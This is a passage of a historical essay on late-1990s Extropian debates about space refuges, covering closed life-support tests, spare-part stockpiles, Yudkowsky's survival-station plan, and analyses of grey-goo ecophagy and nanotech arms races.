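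The other approach is to send many people. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*, Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modelled a settlement that begins with about 12 people and reaches a self-sufficient million within 100 years. Ships carrying 100 to 200 passengers each would arrive roughly every 26 months. The settlement therefore needs decades of traffic from a healthy Earth before it can survive alone. A participant in the forum discussion *Is a near term self sustaining Mars colony impossible* concluded that a colony and a self-sustaining colony are very different goals.

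### Air, water and food

Brown's most testable claim was that nobody had come close to building a completely closed life-support system that could run indefinitely. Closure means the share of what the crew consumes that the habitat itself supplies. Curt Adams pointed out that one group had already tried. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure in the Arizona desert, and stayed for two years. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives its area as 12,700 square metres, with a rainforest, a savanna, a small ocean and 2,500 square metres of farmland. Outside generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, nearly 90 per person, in addition to sunlight.

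The crew grew roughly four-fifths of their food and were often hungry, but the air was a bigger problem. Over about sixteen months the oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. Adams explained that microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, which the concrete absorbed before plants could turn it back into oxygen. He considered this a "humorous result" of building scenery, and thought that Biosphere 2 would probably have worked without it. Brown classed Biosphere 2 as "tried but failed", because on Mars everyone would have died. He also thought it took too much labour. He wanted 1 per cent of the colonists to feed the rest, but with Biosphere 2's methods he expected about 90 per cent of them to be farmers.

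Den Otter concluded that a colony should grow a few efficient plants and not try to recreate nature. He also said that it didn't need to be a fully closed system, since Mars could supply oxygen and water. Later researchers have mostly taken the same minimal approach, and he was right that it works better. But he underestimated the space it would need. He remembered a figure of 8 square feet of algae to keep one person's air in balance. Soviet researchers had needed about 8 square metres, nearly eleven times as much, so he may have remembered the unit wrongly.

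The Soviet programme came first, and others followed in the United States, Japan and Europe, as *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* recounts. "Bioregenerative" means that living things, mainly plants, do the recycling. The main sealed tests with crops differ a good deal in how much of the crew's food they produced, measured by dry weight:

| Test | Crew | Days | Food grown inside |
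|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Soviet Union | 3 | 90 | 48% |
| CEEF, Japan | 2 | 28 | 92–95% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2014 | 3 | 105 | 55% |
| Shenzhen, China, 2016 | 4 | 180 | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 | 370 | 73% |

The Japanese crew did best on food but stayed for only four weeks. The Shenzhen test was not fully sealed. According to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*, the operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19 per cent or carbon dioxide dropped below 500 parts per million. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement* adds that the crew ate sea fish and later admitted they hadn't taken the vitamin pills they were supposed to take.

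Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University, has the strongest results. In its 2014 test the crew recycled their oxygen and water, but *How to establish a bioregenerative life support system* reports that they broke down only 41 per cent of their solid waste and recovered about a fifth of the nitrogen in their urine. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that 69 square metres of crops there could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men, but could absorb that from one man and two women.

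For the longer test, eight volunteers took turns in two groups of four. Li (2018) reported in *Lunar Palace 365 Experiment Sets Record of 200 Days* that the second group's stay of 200 days beat a Russian record of 180. The volunteers grew 35 kinds of plant on 120 square metres and raised mealworms for protein. The second group gave off about 10 per cent more carbon dioxide than the first, so the gas built up, and above 3,000 parts per million it slowed the plants that were supposed to remove it. The researchers brought it back under control by changing the hours of light and the rate at which waste fermented. In planned power cuts of up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million per hour and returned to normal within a day.

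Beihang University's *"Lunar Palace 1" bioregenerative life support system* (2026) still gives the test's overall closure, 98.2 per cent, as the world record. This figure is a share of total mass, most of which is water. Each person used more than 18 kilograms of water a day, all of it recycled, but an adult eats only about 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day. So the crew could bring in over a quarter of their food from outside and hardly lower the overall closure.

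The three hundred people in den Otter's plan would eat about 2,000 tonnes of dry food in 30 years. Even if they matched Lunar Palace 1, they would need to store about a quarter of that, 530 tonnes, and some of it would have to stay edible for three decades. That is a great deal to carry to Mars, though it doesn't rule the plan out. They would also lose air. Lunar Palace 1 leaked only 0.043 per cent of its air per day, which is excellent, but a habitat that leaked into space at the same rate for ten years would lose about four-fifths of its original air and would have to find more nitrogen as well as oxygen.

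The International Space Station recycles with machines instead of plants. NASA announced that its crew now recovers 98 per cent of the water, up from 93 or 94 per cent, thanks to a device that extracts water from the brine left after urine is distilled. If each person uses about a gallon of water a day, that cuts the loss per person from roughly 90 kilograms a year to 28. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports that by May 2024 the device had recovered an estimated 741 kilograms in 612 days of operation. That was six times the mass of the device and everything it had used up, including bladders, odour filters and spares, all of which had to be launched by rocket.

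The newest tests have been more modest than the Chinese ones. In October 2025 Matthias Beach spent two weeks sealed inside SAM, a small habitat at Biosphere 2, with 144 dwarf pea plants. According to the University of Arizona, it was the first trial there since 1994 to combine a person with bioregenerative life support, and its results will go into a database of 22 crops. The team harvested the peas after a week and watched the carbon dioxide rise. SAM (2025) reported that the plants had offset only part of Beach's carbon dioxide, although the university's article *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats* gives the impression that they had absorbed all of it.

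NASA's latest long simulation is about people more than recycling. Four volunteers entered a mock Mars base in Houston in October 2025 for 378 days, and NASA (2025) said it would study how they coped with isolation, limited supplies and broken equipment. They also grew plants, as Engadget's *NASA's second year-long Mars simulation mission ends today* (2026) noted. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, a review published in January 2026, concluded that no current bioregenerative system was mature enough to make even a small base on the Moon or Mars significantly more independent. So Brown's claim still holds fairly well. The Chinese crews came much closer than anybody had in 1999, but only for a year and with supplies from outside.

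### The last 2 per cent of the parts

The crew of Lunar Palace 1 grew wheat under lamps they hadn't made. A cut-off colony would have to replace its lamps, pumps, seals and sensors as they wore out, and none of the sealed tests measured how well people could do that.

The nearest thing to evidence comes from studies of Mars One, a Dutch project that planned to send people to Mars for good. *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission plan*, by Do, Owens and colleagues, calculated what such a settlement would need from Earth. In the first version of the analysis, spare parts made up 62 per cent of the mass delivered after 130 months, because each new crew brought more machines that could break. Growing food increased the need for spares. *Private Mars Colony Project May Not Be Feasible, Study Suggests* quotes Do as saying that the farm would take 875 LED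 lighting systems, which fail over time, and that carrying food was always cheaper. NASA's *Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan* agreed that growing food took more mass than sending it. This comparison assumes that supply ships keep coming. A refuge has to plan for them to stop, so it needs both the farm and the spare lamps.

Suppose a colony of 300 has 10 tonnes of equipment per person, 3,000 tonnes in all, and that an average machine lasts ten years. Then 300 tonnes wear out every year. If the colonists can make 98 per cent of the replacements by mass, they make 294 tonnes and take the other 6 from a stockpile. In general, a stockpile of mass $S$ lasts for

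$$T=\frac{S}{(1-c)\,m}$$

years, where $m$ is the mass that wears out each year and $c$ is the share the colonists can make. With 120 tonnes in store, the colony has 20 years. It would have less than five months if it made nothing, 4 years at 90 per cent, 40 years at 99 and 400 at 99.9. If the colony and its equipment grew by 2 per cent a year, which a new civilisation would presumably want, the 20 years would shrink to about 17.

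Den Otter could take some comfort from this, because 120 tonnes is only 4 per cent of the equipment the colony already has. The hardest parts to make, such as microchips and precision bearings, also tend to be light. Designers of self-copying factories call them "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and can't make them itself.

But the calculation treats all parts as interchangeable, and a colony with a hundred spare chips can still die because it lacks a seal. Suppose the colony needs 100 kinds of essential part, each of which fails on average once every two years. Ten spares of each kind would last exactly 20 years if the failures came at regular intervals. If they come at random, any one kind has only about a 58 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. To have a 95 per cent chance of not running out of anything,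 the colony needs 22 spares of each kind, which increases the stockpile from 120 tonnes to 264. Even this assumes that nothing spoils in storage and that the designers estimated the failure rates correctly.

Colonists could reduce the number of spares by using the same motor or valve wherever possible, by repairing parts, or by taking them from machines they could do without. Do and colleagues suggested 3D printing with material from Mars, which would help with brackets and pipes but less with chips. Getting from 98 to 99.9 per cent means making the difficult parts, along with the tools and pure materials that go into them. Brown wanted hundreds of thousands of people for that industry.

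A general-purpose assembler would make the difficult parts as easily as the simple ones, and if it could also copy itself, the stockpile would hardly matter. Without one, the colonists have to finish their work on Mars before the parts run out. Den Otter guessed in 1999 that uploading was a couple of decades away. More than 27 years later, nobody can upload a human mind, even with all of Earth's industry and science. A colony that left in spring 1999 with 20 years' worth of parts would have run out in 2019.

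## 2000: survival stations in Yudkowsky's Plan to Singularity

Like Brown, Yudkowsky thought poorly of den Otter's Mars base. On 25 March 1999 he told den Otter that its chance of working was effectively zero, and that "at absolute most" den Otter might hope for an O'Neill colony that could support itself once it had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, a message to the Extropians list on 1 January, announced that *The Plan to Singularity* was open to the public. The plan included a colony of that kind, which it called a survival station.

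Nearly all of the plan's 403 kilobytes were about how to build an AI before nanotechnology arrived and how to pay for the work. The stations appear in the 28-kilobyte section 3.5.3, "If nanotech comes first", which covers what to do if that effort fails. Yudkowsky put the section under "Miscellaneous", next to advice on running a solid organisation, and recommended it to readers who were "just in it for the future shock".

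### How much time he thought there was

Yudkowsky dated future technologies in what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and no other technology on his list arrived first and sped it up. He used these dates to work out which races people could still affect.

For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky began with 2015, a prediction that *Wired* magazine had attributed to Drexler in 1995, and adjusted it for other experts' guesses and later news. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2012, a 65 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. After more reported breakthroughs and some large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. The nanotechnology he was forecasting had not arrived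 by 2020, so any actual date will fall outside his 95 per cent range.

Yudkowsky put AI at 2020, ten years behind, but thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. He put uploading at 2040, thirty years behind, and thought it was much harder to speed up and could not come first. That was a problem for den Otter, whose colonists were supposed to wait for uploading. Yudkowsky called all these numbers best guesses.

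Yudkowsky based the early 1999 email that gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance on similar dates. He thought the most realistic date for AI was 2020 and expected nanowar before 2015. At best, his own AI project, Elisson, would finish in 2006, but a nanowar could come as early as 2003. By October 2000 the Singularity Institute was guessing that its AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending on funding.

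In section 3.5.3, Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005. He said he remembered when nanotechnology was a "loony dream" and there was no such thing as a scanning tunnelling microscope, although physicists at IBM built the first one in 1981, when he was one year old. Researchers had since used these microscopes to spell "IBM" in xenon atoms and to make a chemical bond mechanically. These were real advances, but the experimenters moved only a few atoms at a time, with an instrument vastly larger than anything they built with it, so it's hard to tell from their work how many years away a self-copying assembler was.

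Yudkowsky expected war partly because of the history he was reading. In November 1999 he wrote that he had read *The Guns of August*, about the start of the First World War, and was working through a history of Nazi Germany. He was more and more convinced that countries would develop nanoweapons and use them, since people fight real wars "with every possible tool". The Second World War doesn't fit this claim well, because Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas and never used them against each other on the battlefield. But each feared the other's retaliation, and he had already argued that this fear wouldn't restrain anyone with nanoweapons.

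### Four conditions

If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky's top priority was to ensure that some fraction of humanity survived, ahead of saving individuals, himself included. A survival station had to sustain life indefinitely, be able to reproduce into an "acceptably-sized culture", exist before military nanotechnology, and be out of the line of fire.

Sustaining life indefinitely is a much harder requirement than the one Yudkowsky set in March 1999, when a colony only had to last a year without help from Earth. Brown had set the same indefinite standard, and den Otter had rejected it. An assembler would supply spare parts, but it can't make wheat grow faster, and the only sure way to find out whether a sealed habitat stays healthy for twenty years is to run one that long.

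The acceptable size of a culture depends on what it has to do. A station that started with 300 people and grew by 2 per cent a year would take about 350 years to reach 300,000, roughly Brown's minimum for an economy that could support research.

Timing is the hardest condition to meet, at least on Yudkowsky's own guesses. In August 1999 he guessed that military goo would arrive after three months and a working lunar colony after two years, which is 21 months too late. His March 1999 proposal had avoided this problem by starting with rockets. He gave up that advantage in the plan, where people would launch the stations after nanotechnology was invented, in whatever time was left before somebody turned it into weapons.

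Meeting the other conditions also takes time. A station is safer the farther it is from Earth, but an ordinary trip to Mars lasts more than half a year, which is longer than Yudkowsky had allowed before the weapons. A larger, better-equipped station would have better prospects over the centuries, but would take longer to build and launch.

### Design-ahead

Yudkowsky's answer was design-ahead: doing design work before the assembler arrived, so that people would have less to do in the dangerous months afterward. He had asked the list for ideas about this seven weeks before he published the plan.

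The discussion began with Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, the movement's organisation. Burch asked how quickly a small group with a general-purpose assembler, working outside the aerospace companies, could get people off Earth for good. The group would want to escape legal limits on technologies such as genetic engineering, and to be some distance away if "Really Bad Stuff" happened. Within the hour Yudkowsky called the question extremely important. He asked whether any planning done now could reduce the time or the number of people needed to turn an assembler into one self-sustaining settlement in Earth orbit. (Earth orbit is a poor place to be out of the line of fire.)

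Burch wanted to start with a base on the Moon, where raw material was quickest to reach. It could be a temporary haven, from which people would move on to more distant and scattered settlements. This makes the timing easier, because the first ship only has to get a crew, an assembler and some supplies away before the war, and the crew can work on surviving indefinitely once they are safe. His list of twelve items of equipment included life support, a booster that burned fuel an assembler could make, a standard robotic spacecraft, a rover, a lunar lander and "(Maybe) a spacesuit".

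Doug Jones, a rocket engineer at XCOR Aerospace, answered that the job needed three people, including himself. He thought it should take only hours, given a little design work in advance and some very clever software. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad to hear it but didn't think he could rely on that. He asked how much the designers would need to know about the assembler beforehand. The first nanotechnology might be "soft", made of something like protein, and a design for a diamond rocket would then be useless. He also asked whether it was harder to build a spaceship in a vat with hard nanotechnology or to build soft goo that could reproduce in the wild. If the goo is easier, the weapons will probably come first, however well the planners prepare. Jones didn't answer that question.

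Jones did answer the others, with figures. If the nanotechnology was soft, the rocket would be made of ordinary metals, and small robots would run ordinary machine tools. Crawlers a tenth of a millimetre long, each mostly a welding charge, would burn themselves up to weld the fuel tanks. An engineer would describe a valve to the software, choose one of its designs, and have the finished part in little more than an hour.

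Yudkowsky estimated that one gigawatt of power could make 100 kilograms of propane and liquid oxygen a second from carbon dioxide and water. That is 10 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what the mixture releases when it burns, so he allowed for no losses. He expected 1,000 kilograms a second if the oxygen came from the air and the fuel from plant matter. At that rate, it would take under 12 hours to make 40,000 tons, enough to put about 500 tons into orbit or 100 tons on the Moon. He thought the rocket could be manufactured in a day if the machines multiplied like bacteria. He allowed a week in all because he wanted to launch a few rockets and study the results before riding one himself.

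A colony of 300 people with ten tons of equipment each would need thirty of these launches to reach the Moon. The rocket would weigh about thirteen times as much as the Saturn V that carried astronauts there. Jones put its noise at 120 decibels from 100 kilometres away, and warned that an empty stage weighing 1,000 tons would come down 200 kilometres away. Yudkowsky had asked whether the method could evacuate cities, and Jones replied that it would be hard to evacuate Los Angeles that way.

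Leaving unnoticed would also be hard. A launch on that scale by an unknown group would reveal to every government that the group had an assembler. According to Yudkowsky, nuclear powers would by then be considering whether to strike before a rival got one. Burch had seen part of this problem and warned that the launch site might not stay secure for long once the group started launching hardware.

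Brown, more cautiously, estimated that perhaps 75 per cent of the lead time and 10 per cent of the spending could come before the assembler. In the fuller text that den Otter quoted in his reply, Brown wanted people to look for a launch site, negotiate with the local government and draw up preliminary designs a good five to eight years before anyone expected an assembler. If those years are the 75 per cent, the remaining quarter takes 20 to 32 months. One could also take three quarters off Yudkowsky's two years, which leaves six months. Either way, Brown's station would be ready after the military goo, and Jones's well before it.

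Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, held a view closer to Jones's. He wrote that if the right elements were at hand, builders could have plenty of power within a couple of weeks, so everything would depend on the designs. On his view design-ahead might decide who survived, while on Brown's it would help a great deal but not be enough. Estimates of how long people would need after the breakthrough ranged from a week to more than two years, a difference of about a hundredfold, and nobody in the discussion had built either an assembler or a closed habitat.

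Brown also pointed out that nobody could schedule the work without a firm date for the assembler. If it came in 2010, serious preparations should begin between 2002 and 2005, but if it came in 2002, the earliest year in Yudkowsky's range, they should have begun between 1994 and 1997. Brown advised starting early and putting some effort into better forecasts. People could begin a colonisation plan at once for very little money.

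Den Otter wanted a habitat for 100 to 1,000 people as part of a larger "Ascension Initiative", which would also include shelters on Earth for survivors of a nuclear war or another disaster that didn't involve nanotechnology. Another group would write software for replicators to make the colony's tools, buildings and food. His habitat had to sustain its crew only until they could "transcend", whereas the people in Yudkowsky's had to found a new society.

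In the plan, Yudkowsky called design-ahead of survival stations a long-term project that people could begin without waiting for any other part of his programme. As a first step, he could imagine funding a paper on what it would take to produce a station, and thought even that would be an improvement. He said anyone with a research question should ask the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group (1997), a nonprofit within the National Space Society that he thought might already have studied the subject. Its newsletter gives the group's mission as promoting nanotechnology to help people settle space. The group's president was still asking whether to teach the space movement about nanotechnology or the other way round.

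Yudkowsky thought the Singularity Institute would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that it could last at least three years. That would pay for two programmers. With more money it would hire more programmers, and with more still it would begin other projects, including "looking into nanotech survival stations". The stations therefore came later in the budget, even though he called them the first priority if nanotechnology came first. But a paper was a sensible place to begin, since finding out whether Jones or Brown was closer to the truth would have cost little.

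### The plan's other responses

Yudkowsky thought a brute-force seed AI would be a better response to nanotechnology than survival stations. The "single most effective strategy" was to design the AI in advance and run it as soon as nanotechnology supplied fast enough computers. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which made it about a billionth as smart as Kasparov, and that it won by speed. (The usual figure is 200 million positions a second.) In the same way, an AI that could see what needed improving in itself might make up for its stupidity by searching through far more possibilities. He didn't know whether a machine could reach human intelligence this way, but he thought human evolution suggested that it was worth trying.

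This approach was attractive because it could be fast. Yudkowsky expected molecular computers to be one of the first products of nanotechnology, and perhaps something engineers would need before they could build an assembler. They might also be on sale to anyone. The time between nanotechnology and the Singularity would then be little longer than the time it took to make the computers. The AI would also end the danger, which a station could only wait out, and it needed no rocket or crew. But the designers couldn't test the complete program beforehand, because it was meant to use more computing power than anybody had. It would first run in the middle of an emergency, and if they had misjudged its behaviour, they might have no second chance.

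His next resort was "emergency neurotranscendence", in which doctors would attach tiny devices to a person's neurons in the hope of making them clever enough to write the brute-force AI or save humanity in some other way. He recognized that machines that can operate inside a living body are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. The planners would have to rely on design-ahead, trust the altruism of whoever controlled the technology, or skip many safety precautions. The stations face much the same difficulty because life support, unlike a weapon, has to work without killing the people who depend on it.

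In a gentler proposal, which could begin with equipment available in 2000, people would watch their own brain activity on a scanner and learn to notice when they were rationalising. Yudkowsky hoped that these people, whom he called Zetetics, would be unusually hard to corrupt. He suggested that a desperate government might trust them with nanotechnology, but he called that a fringe probability and mentioned it mainly because Zetetics "seem like nice people to have around".

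The stations, the AI and the brain enhancement all depended on Yudkowsky's group getting nanotechnology early. He called this a key point, and proposed making sure that Zyvex and the other independent laboratories knew about the group. He thought an endorsement from Drexler might also help. This is the weakest part of the section, because if the US government confiscated the technology, as he had expected in August 1999, Zyvex would have nothing left to share.

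For a nuclear war, Yudkowsky suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative" rather than a survival station. It would store research insights and detailed techniques for AI and computing in a form and a place likely to outlast the war. A more detailed time capsule might be designed for a thousand-year interruption. The survivors would face the race between AI and nanotechnology again, and the archive would give AI a head start.

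### Whether survivors would get there "sooner or later"

Yudkowsky wanted to save the species first so that the survivors could still bring about the Singularity. "If intelligence survives in the Solar System," he wrote, "there will be a Singularity, sooner or later." He reasoned that, given enough time, someone would code an AI.

His arithmetic for choosing between plans shows how much depends on this. He imagined one action that leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with 50 per cent, and another that leads to nanowar with 20 per cent and to the Singularity with 45. The remaining probability, 20 per cent in the first case and 35 in the second, belongs to futures in which neither has happened yet. Count the Singularity as worth 1 and nanowar as worth 0, and let $r$ be the value of those unfinished futures. The safer action is better if

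$$0.45 + 0.35\,r > 0.50 + 0.20\,r,$$

which means if $r$ is more than one third. If everyone who survives gets to the Singularity eventually, $r$ is close to 1 and safety wins easily. If most survivors fail later on, the riskier action may be better. The same goes for a station, which is worth building only if its crew has a decent chance of getting somewhere.

"Given enough time" assumes that they will have enough time. Suppose that in each year the survivors have a chance $a$ of creating a safe AI and a chance $e$ of dying out. The chance that the AI comes first is

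$$\frac{a}{a+e}.$$

If nothing can kill the survivors, $e$ is zero and they eventually succeed, however small $a$ is. If they are as likely to die out in any year as to succeed, they have an even chance of success. A station that first needs 350 years to grow to 300,000 people has about a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long if its annual risk of dying out is one in a thousand, but only a 3 per cent chance if the risk is one in a hundred. The survivors would have to cut the risk quickly for Yudkowsky's claim to be true, perhaps by building more stations far apart.

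They would also need the means to build an AI. Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky argued that a private effort would probably be too slow and that the work should be spread "across the shoulders of a planet". He noted that the cost of a chip factory kept doubling, and worried that computers would stop improving if customers lost interest. He quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy's estimate that AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and 0.3 of that is roughly 40,000. Yudkowsky hoped that much of McCarthy's list was already done, but a few hundred survivors would be unlikely to include even one scientist of Einstein's ability.

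An assembler would remove part of this problem, because the crew could make molecular computers without a chip industry. If they also had the design for the brute-force AI, they would have much less research left to do. Storing that design on the station, along with the archive meant for Australia, would improve the crew's chances more than adding a few hundred people. Without the design, they would have to preserve most of science while their numbers grew, and they might not succeed. *Why safety is not safe*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the present window of opportunity may close, and that nobody can know whether it would reopen.

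The crew of a station would then have to develop AI before nanotechnology killed them, which people on Earth had failed to do. In January 1999, Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would do better after a nuclear war, partly because he expected frightened people to turn against harmless ways of raising intelligence more than against destructive nanotechnology. The crew would start with nanotechnology and without AI, the order of events he most wanted to avoid. They would also be keeping the nanotechnology in a sealed habitat, where one of the foolish experiments he had worried about in 1997 could kill everyone. A small crew that had just seen Earth destroyed might agree on strict rules more easily than rival governments do, but its descendants would have to keep following them.

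AI might also be impossible, or take so long that it makes no difference. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "Singularity", explored this possibility in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In his scenario, strong AI still hasn't arrived by 2040. General assemblers never arrive either, because engineers would have needed something like AI to make them work, so nobody needs a station against nanowar. Yudkowsky's argument fails if people can build assemblers but not AI. The survivors would then have to live with the danger for as long as they lasted.

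### Obsolete after July 2000

In a notice in version 1.0.10 of the plan, last modified on 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky warned readers that much of the document had become obsolete since the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and the institute planned to have a private team build a seed AI in three stages rather than work by open-source methods. The instructions for founding an institute were out of date because he and his colleagues had founded one. He attributed the changes mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the old strategies would still be a valid fallback.

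None of the changes he listed concerned the stations, so he hadn't expressly withdrawn them. But his new confidence in small teams affects the case for them. If a private team could build a seed AI within a few years, it had a better chance of finishing before nanotechnology arrived, in which case nobody would need a station. A small group of survivors might also be able to build a seed AI, which makes "sooner or later" easier to believe than when he thought the work would take a planet's software industry.

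In February 2002 Yudkowsky still thought a refuge might let a small crew survive military nanotechnology and engineered viruses. He later told readers to assume that anything he had written in 2001 or earlier was by a different person with the same name.

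## 2000 to 2006: whether replicators could destroy the biosphere and reach a station

Yudkowsky's plan did not estimate how fast replicators could consume the living world or what might slow them down. A few months later, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) provided such an estimate. Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, wrote it soon after the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarming essay on new technologies in *Wired*. "Ecophagy" was Freitas's word for eating the environment. Yudkowsky and others commented on his drafts.

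### Heat as a warning

Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. It would weigh $1.7\times10^{-18}$ kilograms. All living things together weigh about $5\times10^{15}$ kilograms, and their carbon would be enough for $1.2\times10^{15}$ kilograms of replicators. If nothing slowed it down, the outbreak would take a time

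$$t=\tau\,\ln\frac{M}{M_0},$$

where $\tau$ is the copying time, $M_0$ the mass of the first machine and $M$ the final mass. The answer is 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. The formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it exists. If every machine has to be complete first, the outbreak needs 109 doublings, or about three hours.

Replicators couldn't spread that fast from one place. The wind carries small particles at about 10 metres a second, so an accidental outbreak from a single laboratory would need roughly a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who had scattered replicators over a hundred sites beforehand would need only three days, or 40 minutes with a million sites.

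Heat slows both. Freitas took Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of machinery releases about 100 megajoules, unless the designers have gone to great trouble to save energy. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. For the last doubling, when the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere, the shortest possible time is

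$$t=\frac{E}{kT^4-S},$$

where $E$ is the waste heat, $kT^4$ the power that the Earth radiates at temperature $T$, and $S$ the power it absorbs from the Sun. If the planet warms by no more than 4°C, which Freitas thought was about the change that climatologists would notice at once, the answer is roughly 20 months.

Faster copying doesn't avoid this limit. Replicators that double every 100 seconds would weigh 50 million tonnes within three hours, after eating only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. By then they would give off about 5,000 times as much power as humanity used in 2000, enough to warm the planet by nearly 20°C if they continued. To hold the planet at that temperature, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 would take about seven months. Satellites with infrared cameras would detect them. Slower replicators could avoid being detected by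 their heat, but they would need many years, during which inspectors could look for them in samples of soil, water and air.

The figure of 20 months is probably too long, though. It allows for $5\times10^{23}$ joules of waste heat in the last doubling, but Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release only about $10^{23}$. As he recognised, replicators that lived on biomass alone might therefore run out of fuel before they had turned it all into machinery. They would still kill everything, and at the same 4°C of warming they could burn the whole biosphere in about four months. The limit would also be much weaker if designers could make replicators that used less energy. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, though nobody had a design that efficient. At that level, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds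 without boiling the replicators' food.

Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves far less time to respond. In it, sunlight-powered replicators float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. If they were already spread evenly, they could blot out the Sun in two days. Existing instruments would detect them when they blocked 1 per cent of the light, three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Freitas proposed catching them with a fleet of machines that could not copy themselves. Defenders would launch 88 kilograms of these machines from each of a million sites, and the fleet would drag a very fine net down through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Most living things can survive a day of darkness, so this might be soon enough if somebody had built the fleet in advance.

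All of Freitas's reassuring conclusions depend on such preparations, because a warning helps only people who can act on it. He assumed that the defenders would have nanotechnology as good as the replicators'. In August 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that shields against grey goo would take a year and a lunar colony two years. By those guesses, if goo escaped at the very beginning, a 20-month outbreak would leave time for the shields but not the colony, and a four-month outbreak would leave time for neither.

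Freitas had a weaker answer to deliberate attack, which was Yudkowsky's concern. An attacker's machines could multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start killing. While the machines are multiplying, defenders have three advantages: they can prepare overwhelming numbers in advance, their own machines don't have to copy themselves, and breaking a machine takes less effort than building one. Once the killing starts, only the first advantage fully remains. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of such machines inside a person could kill in one second, while a milligram would take some 60 years. Finding them at the milligram stage would require a hundred billion microscopic inspectors in every human body. He recommended infrared surveillance, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate moratorium on experiments with replicators that forage for themselves.

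### Factories that cannot escape

In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers don't need a replicator that can live in the wild. Engineers could fix the molecular machines in place inside a factory, where each one would do its job and pass the product along. The factory could still make the parts of a second factory, so production could grow exponentially, but each factory would depend on its owners for power, purified chemicals and instructions.

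Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones. He complained that the fear of grey goo had made rational debate harder and distracted people from strategic competition. He had helped start that fear by warning in *Engines of Creation* that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers. He and Phoenix now held that a runaway replicator could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering, and that deliberate abuse was the more serious danger. Freitas had also thought an accident highly unlikely.

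*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends two ways to make even a true replicator safer. In a "broadcast architecture" the machine receives its instructions from outside, so it stops when the signal stops. In a "vitamin architecture" it needs an ingredient that it can't find in nature. These precautions work only if designers use them. The *Supplemental FAQ* of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that planned to build refuges in space, warns of hobbyists who make useless goo "just because they can". Hobbyists are unlikely to manage this while it takes years of expert work, but they might once the factories and design software are common.

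If Phoenix and Drexler were right, the main reason to build a station is the risk of war, because a factory that can't escape can still produce weapons.

### Why equal rivals might fight

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the 1997 paper that warned of an arms race between equal rivals. He based the warning on two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if getting ahead gives a country a real advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first does.

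Factories that copy themselves make the race unstable because a small delay becomes a large disadvantage. If they double every 15 minutes, a country that starts an hour late is four doublings behind, so its rival has 16 times as many factories until one side runs short of material. Gubrud thought a complete build-up might take as little as a day, and that a lead of a few to one could be enough to make an attack look safe. He considered near-Earth orbit the least stable place because weapons there would have the shortest distances to cover, and some might strike at the speed of light.

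Peterson, Miller and Duettmann pointed out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that design-ahead makes this worse. They hoped that rival countries would design a shared defence in advance and switch it on together. But a country with finished weapon designs could attack as soon as it could build them, and the others would know this. Each would have a reason to strike first even if nobody wanted a war, and they saw "no simple answer" to this. Yudkowsky had hoped that design-ahead would get a station's crew away in time, but it would save weapon designers just as much time.

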